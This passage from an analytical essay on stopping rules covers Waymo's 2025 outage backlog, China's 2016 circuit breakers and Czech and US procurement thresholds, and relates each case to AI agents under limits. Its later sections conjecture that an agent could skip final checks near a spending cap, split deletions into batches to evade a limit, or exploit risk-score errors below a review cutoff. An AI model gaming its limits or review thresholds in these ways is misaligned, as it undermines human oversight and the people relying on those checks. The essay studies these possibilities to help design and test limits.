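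Better recognition made more difference. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The Tempe crash involved a badly set limit and a noisy measure, but it wasn't a Goodhart failure, because nothing had learned to get around the rule.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests remote confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San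 Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo then suspended the service.

A rule like this can work well for years because dark signals are rare and staff reply quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a power cut raises demand to 30. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait five minutes. If the cars had asked a third less often, no backlog would have formed. A little extra caution can therefore do little harm on most days but cause long delays during a power cut.

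The waiting cars also got in one another's way. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that staff may need to free some cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Phone network failures may have made things worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled mobile networks, which Waymo's account doesn't mention. If some cars couldn't reach anyone, hiring more staff would not have helped them.

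As in the queueing models, the right threshold depends on how busy the reviewers are, and Waymo's rule didn't adjust enough to their workload. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

This change may give the car better evidence as well as loosen the rule. Suppose that on an ordinary day, one in ten signals that look dark to the car is actually working, so it makes sense for the car to ask. During a known power cut, the figure might be one in a thousand, so the car can be more confident without taking more risk. Waymo hasn't explained how its software uses the information, so it's unclear how much of the change comes from better evidence and how much from a lower standard.

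Two later incidents don't settle whether the looser setting works, because neither came from dark signals. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several got stuck on flooded streets in November. These incidents do show that many of the fleet's cars can still fail at once in situations that information about power cuts doesn't address.

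Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that, days after the flooding, Waymo suspended all service in the city before further storms arrived. This is a much blunter stopping rule, in which one decision covers every car. It prevents many safe journeys, but no car has to stop in the road and wait for an answer.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, who argued after the power cut that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A good record on ordinary days can't provide that proof, because on those days the cars rarely all need help at the same time.

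The same thing could happen to a company that runs the clean-up agent on 1,000 employees' folders. If the backup server went offline, none of the agents could check for a second copy, and all of them might ask the same small IT team. Waiting to delete a file would usually do less harm than the waiting in San Francisco, which blocked roads. But an agent that stopped halfway through moving a shared database could keep everyone from using it.

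### Circuit breakers and the magnet effect

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices fall by a set amount. Exchanges use it to interrupt panic selling. China introduced one for its whole stock market in early January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day.

The market reached both limits on Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on Thursday 7 January. On both days, it hit the second limit within minutes of reopening after the first halt. Regulators then suspended the rule after four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility.

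One explanation is the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a trading halt pushes prices towards the level that triggers it. Nobody can sell during a halt, so some investors sell early when one seems likely, which lowers prices and brings the halt closer.

Two days in a falling market can't show that this happened, because prices might have fallen just as far without the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a mathematical model that, as MIT Sloan explains, compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, trading and volatility rise sharply as prices near the limit, and the higher volatility makes a halt more likely. Chen and colleagues report that their analysis of market data supports these predictions.

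When two limits are close together, higher volatility can make the market much more likely to reach the second. Suppose an index reopens 5% down, with no tendency to rise or fall and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point over an hour. Its chance of falling to 7% down within that hour is about 5%. If fear of the next halt doubles the standard deviation to 2 points, the chance rises to about 32%. China's limits were only 2 points apart, so they may have been badly placed as well as provoking a reaction.

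Other evidence from the Chinese episode is consistent with this but thin. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that reached their individual daily price ceilings during the market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards those ceilings was six times as strong when the index came within 3 percentage points of a market-wide halt. Only a small group of shares hit their ceilings.

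Some studies have found no magnet effect. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) compared futures on Japan's Nikkei index in Osaka with similar contracts in Singapore, where the price limits were looser. They found no sign that Osaka's prices were drawn towards the limits, although some trading moved to Singapore as the limits approached. Arak and Cook (1997) also found no magnet effect in US Treasury bond futures. Both studies concern price limits on single contracts. The effect probably depends on how complete the halt is and whether traders can trade elsewhere, since those who can have less reason to rush than those who face a halt across the whole market.

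The trigger for the halt may matter too. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility instead of price reduces the pull. But traders might learn to anticipate that trigger as well, and a model can't show how quickly they would.

Where the magnet effect occurs, it resembles Goodhart's original observation. The size of a price fall is a proxy for panic, but it becomes a less reliable measure of panic once part of the fall comes from traders reacting to the rule. Unlike most gaming, which avoids the stop, this reaction brings it closer.

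An AI agent might react to a limit in a similar way. If training gives no credit for unfinished work, an agent could learn to skip its last checks when it nears its spending cap, so that it can delete the remaining files before the run ends. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by giving the same agent the same folder with different amounts of budget left and counting how often it checks a file before deleting it.

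### Contracts just below the limit

Governments often require fewer formalities for contracts below a certain value. In July 2006, the Czech Republic introduced new limits below which public bodies could choose which firms to invite to bid, as long as they invited at least five. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that contracts then clustered just below the limits, especially in construction and services.

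Figures in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (Palguta and Pertold, 2015), an earlier draft, imply that about four times as many construction contracts as expected, and twice as many service contracts, fell in a narrow band below the limit. The surplus was about 11% of all contracts awarded under the new procedure. These figures may differ from those in the final version.

The timing is good evidence that officials were responding to the rule. The clusters weren't there before the reform, and the one in construction stayed at the limit even as inflation changed what that sum could buy. If public bodies had just needed many projects of that size, the cluster should have moved with prices.

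The officials' motives are harder to establish. Among the manipulated contracts, the winner was three times as likely to be a firm with hidden owners, which suggests corruption in some cases. But such firms won only 2.6% of contracts overall. If the usual rate near the limits was similar, tripling it gives about 8%, so most of the manipulated contracts went to firms with traceable owners. Some officials may just have wanted to avoid the work of an open competition.

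The clustering also makes a limit harder to evaluate. A common method compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it and assumes they are otherwise alike. Palguta and Pertold point out that this assumption fails when officials choose which side a contract falls on. A developer who compared an agent's actions at risk scores of 49 and 51 to see whether human review at 50 prevented harm could make the same mistake.

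US officials also cluster their contracts below a limit, but the evidence suggests that the limit was too strict. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Officials could use simpler procedures for purchases up to $100,000, and the government raised this limit to $150,000 for the 2011 fiscal year. The cluster moved to the new limit. Carril estimates that the change led to about 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth more than $500 million, so the old limit had been preventing purchases as well as shrinking them.

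Contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 also went better once officials had more discretion. Average cost overruns fell by 32% and delays by 7%. An index combining five measures of quality improved by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

Carril compares contracts around a limit that officials responded to, so his results face the problem that Palguta and Pertold describe. He argues that selection is unlikely to explain his results, because if the old rules had been screening out wasteful purchases, removing them should have made the average contract worse. Average quality just below $100,000 also hardly changed when the cluster moved away. His measures mostly record how smoothly a contract ran rather than how useful the purchase was, although they agreed with officials' ratings in a sample of computing projects.

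Carril's model explains how discretion can help in one country and do damage in another. He estimates that about 82% of US contracting officers act in the government's interest, and that the stricter procedures cost an average of $12,800 per contract. That cost is roughly fixed, while the waste from a bad official grows with the size of the contract. As a simplified example, suppose the other 18% would waste a fifth of any contract they controlled. The expected waste is then 3.6% of the contract's value, so the rules are worthwhile for contracts above about $356,000. If half of officials were wasteful, the rules would be worthwhile above $128,000.

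This helps explain why the findings from the two countries differ. The Czech Republic ranked 123rd of 142 countries for official favouritism in a 2011 survey that Palguta and Pertold cite, so a limit that suited US officials could have been far too generous for Czech officials.

In Carril's full model, the best US limit is about $345,000 in 2019 dollars. That is well outside the range of contracts he used to fit the model, and he assumes that raising the limit doesn't attract or create more wasteful officials. The Czech evidence is a reason to doubt that assumption. In 2025 the US government raised the limit from $250,000 to $350,000 to adjust for inflation, according to a memo from the Department of Energy (2025). A limit fixed in dollars gets stricter as prices rise, much as a fixed count of refusals gets stricter in longer agent sessions.

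Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, found that Colombian officials got below a limit both by reducing the value of contracts and by splitting large ones into several. Carril found little sign of splitting in the US, where regulations forbid it and auditors look for it. The clean-up agent could get past a limit on how many files it may delete at once by deleting them in batches, so that limit, like the one on compensation payments, should apply to the total.

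### What does not carry over to AI agents

Carril's 82% describes a workforce of about 35,000 officials who differ from one another. Some of them waste money, but the losses average out across thousands of contracts. Copies of one AI model tend to share the same faults, so if a developer thinks there is an 18% chance that a model will misuse a looser limit, that is roughly the chance that nearly every copy will misuse it. The expected loss may be the same as with the officials, but running more copies doesn't bring the actual loss closer to it. An organisation that couldn't survive the bad case should set a stricter limit for agents than Carril's calculation suggests.

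Officials dislike paperwork and traders fear losing money, so both also have their own reasons to react to a limit as soon as they hear of it. An agent has no such reason unless its training or instructions penalize stopping. But an official who splits a contract risks being caught and punished, a threat that may do little to deter an agent. Agents might game a similar limit, as research on strategic classification suggests, but we therefore can't use the size of the Czech clusters to predict how much.

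A developer can apply Palguta and Pertold's method to an agent by plotting the risk scores of its actions before and after introducing a cutoff, and looking for a new cluster just below it. A cluster would show where a reviewer should look first, but it would not prove that the extra actions were harmful. If there were no cluster, the agent might still be exploiting errors in the score, since an action whose risk is underestimated can score far below the cutoff.

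Stopping rules are also easier to test on agents than on markets. A developer can repeat an agent's run under several limits, but nobody can rerun 4 January 2016 without the circuit breaker. Reviewers are harder to test repeatedly, because a person who has already seen a dangerous request will be looking for it the second time.
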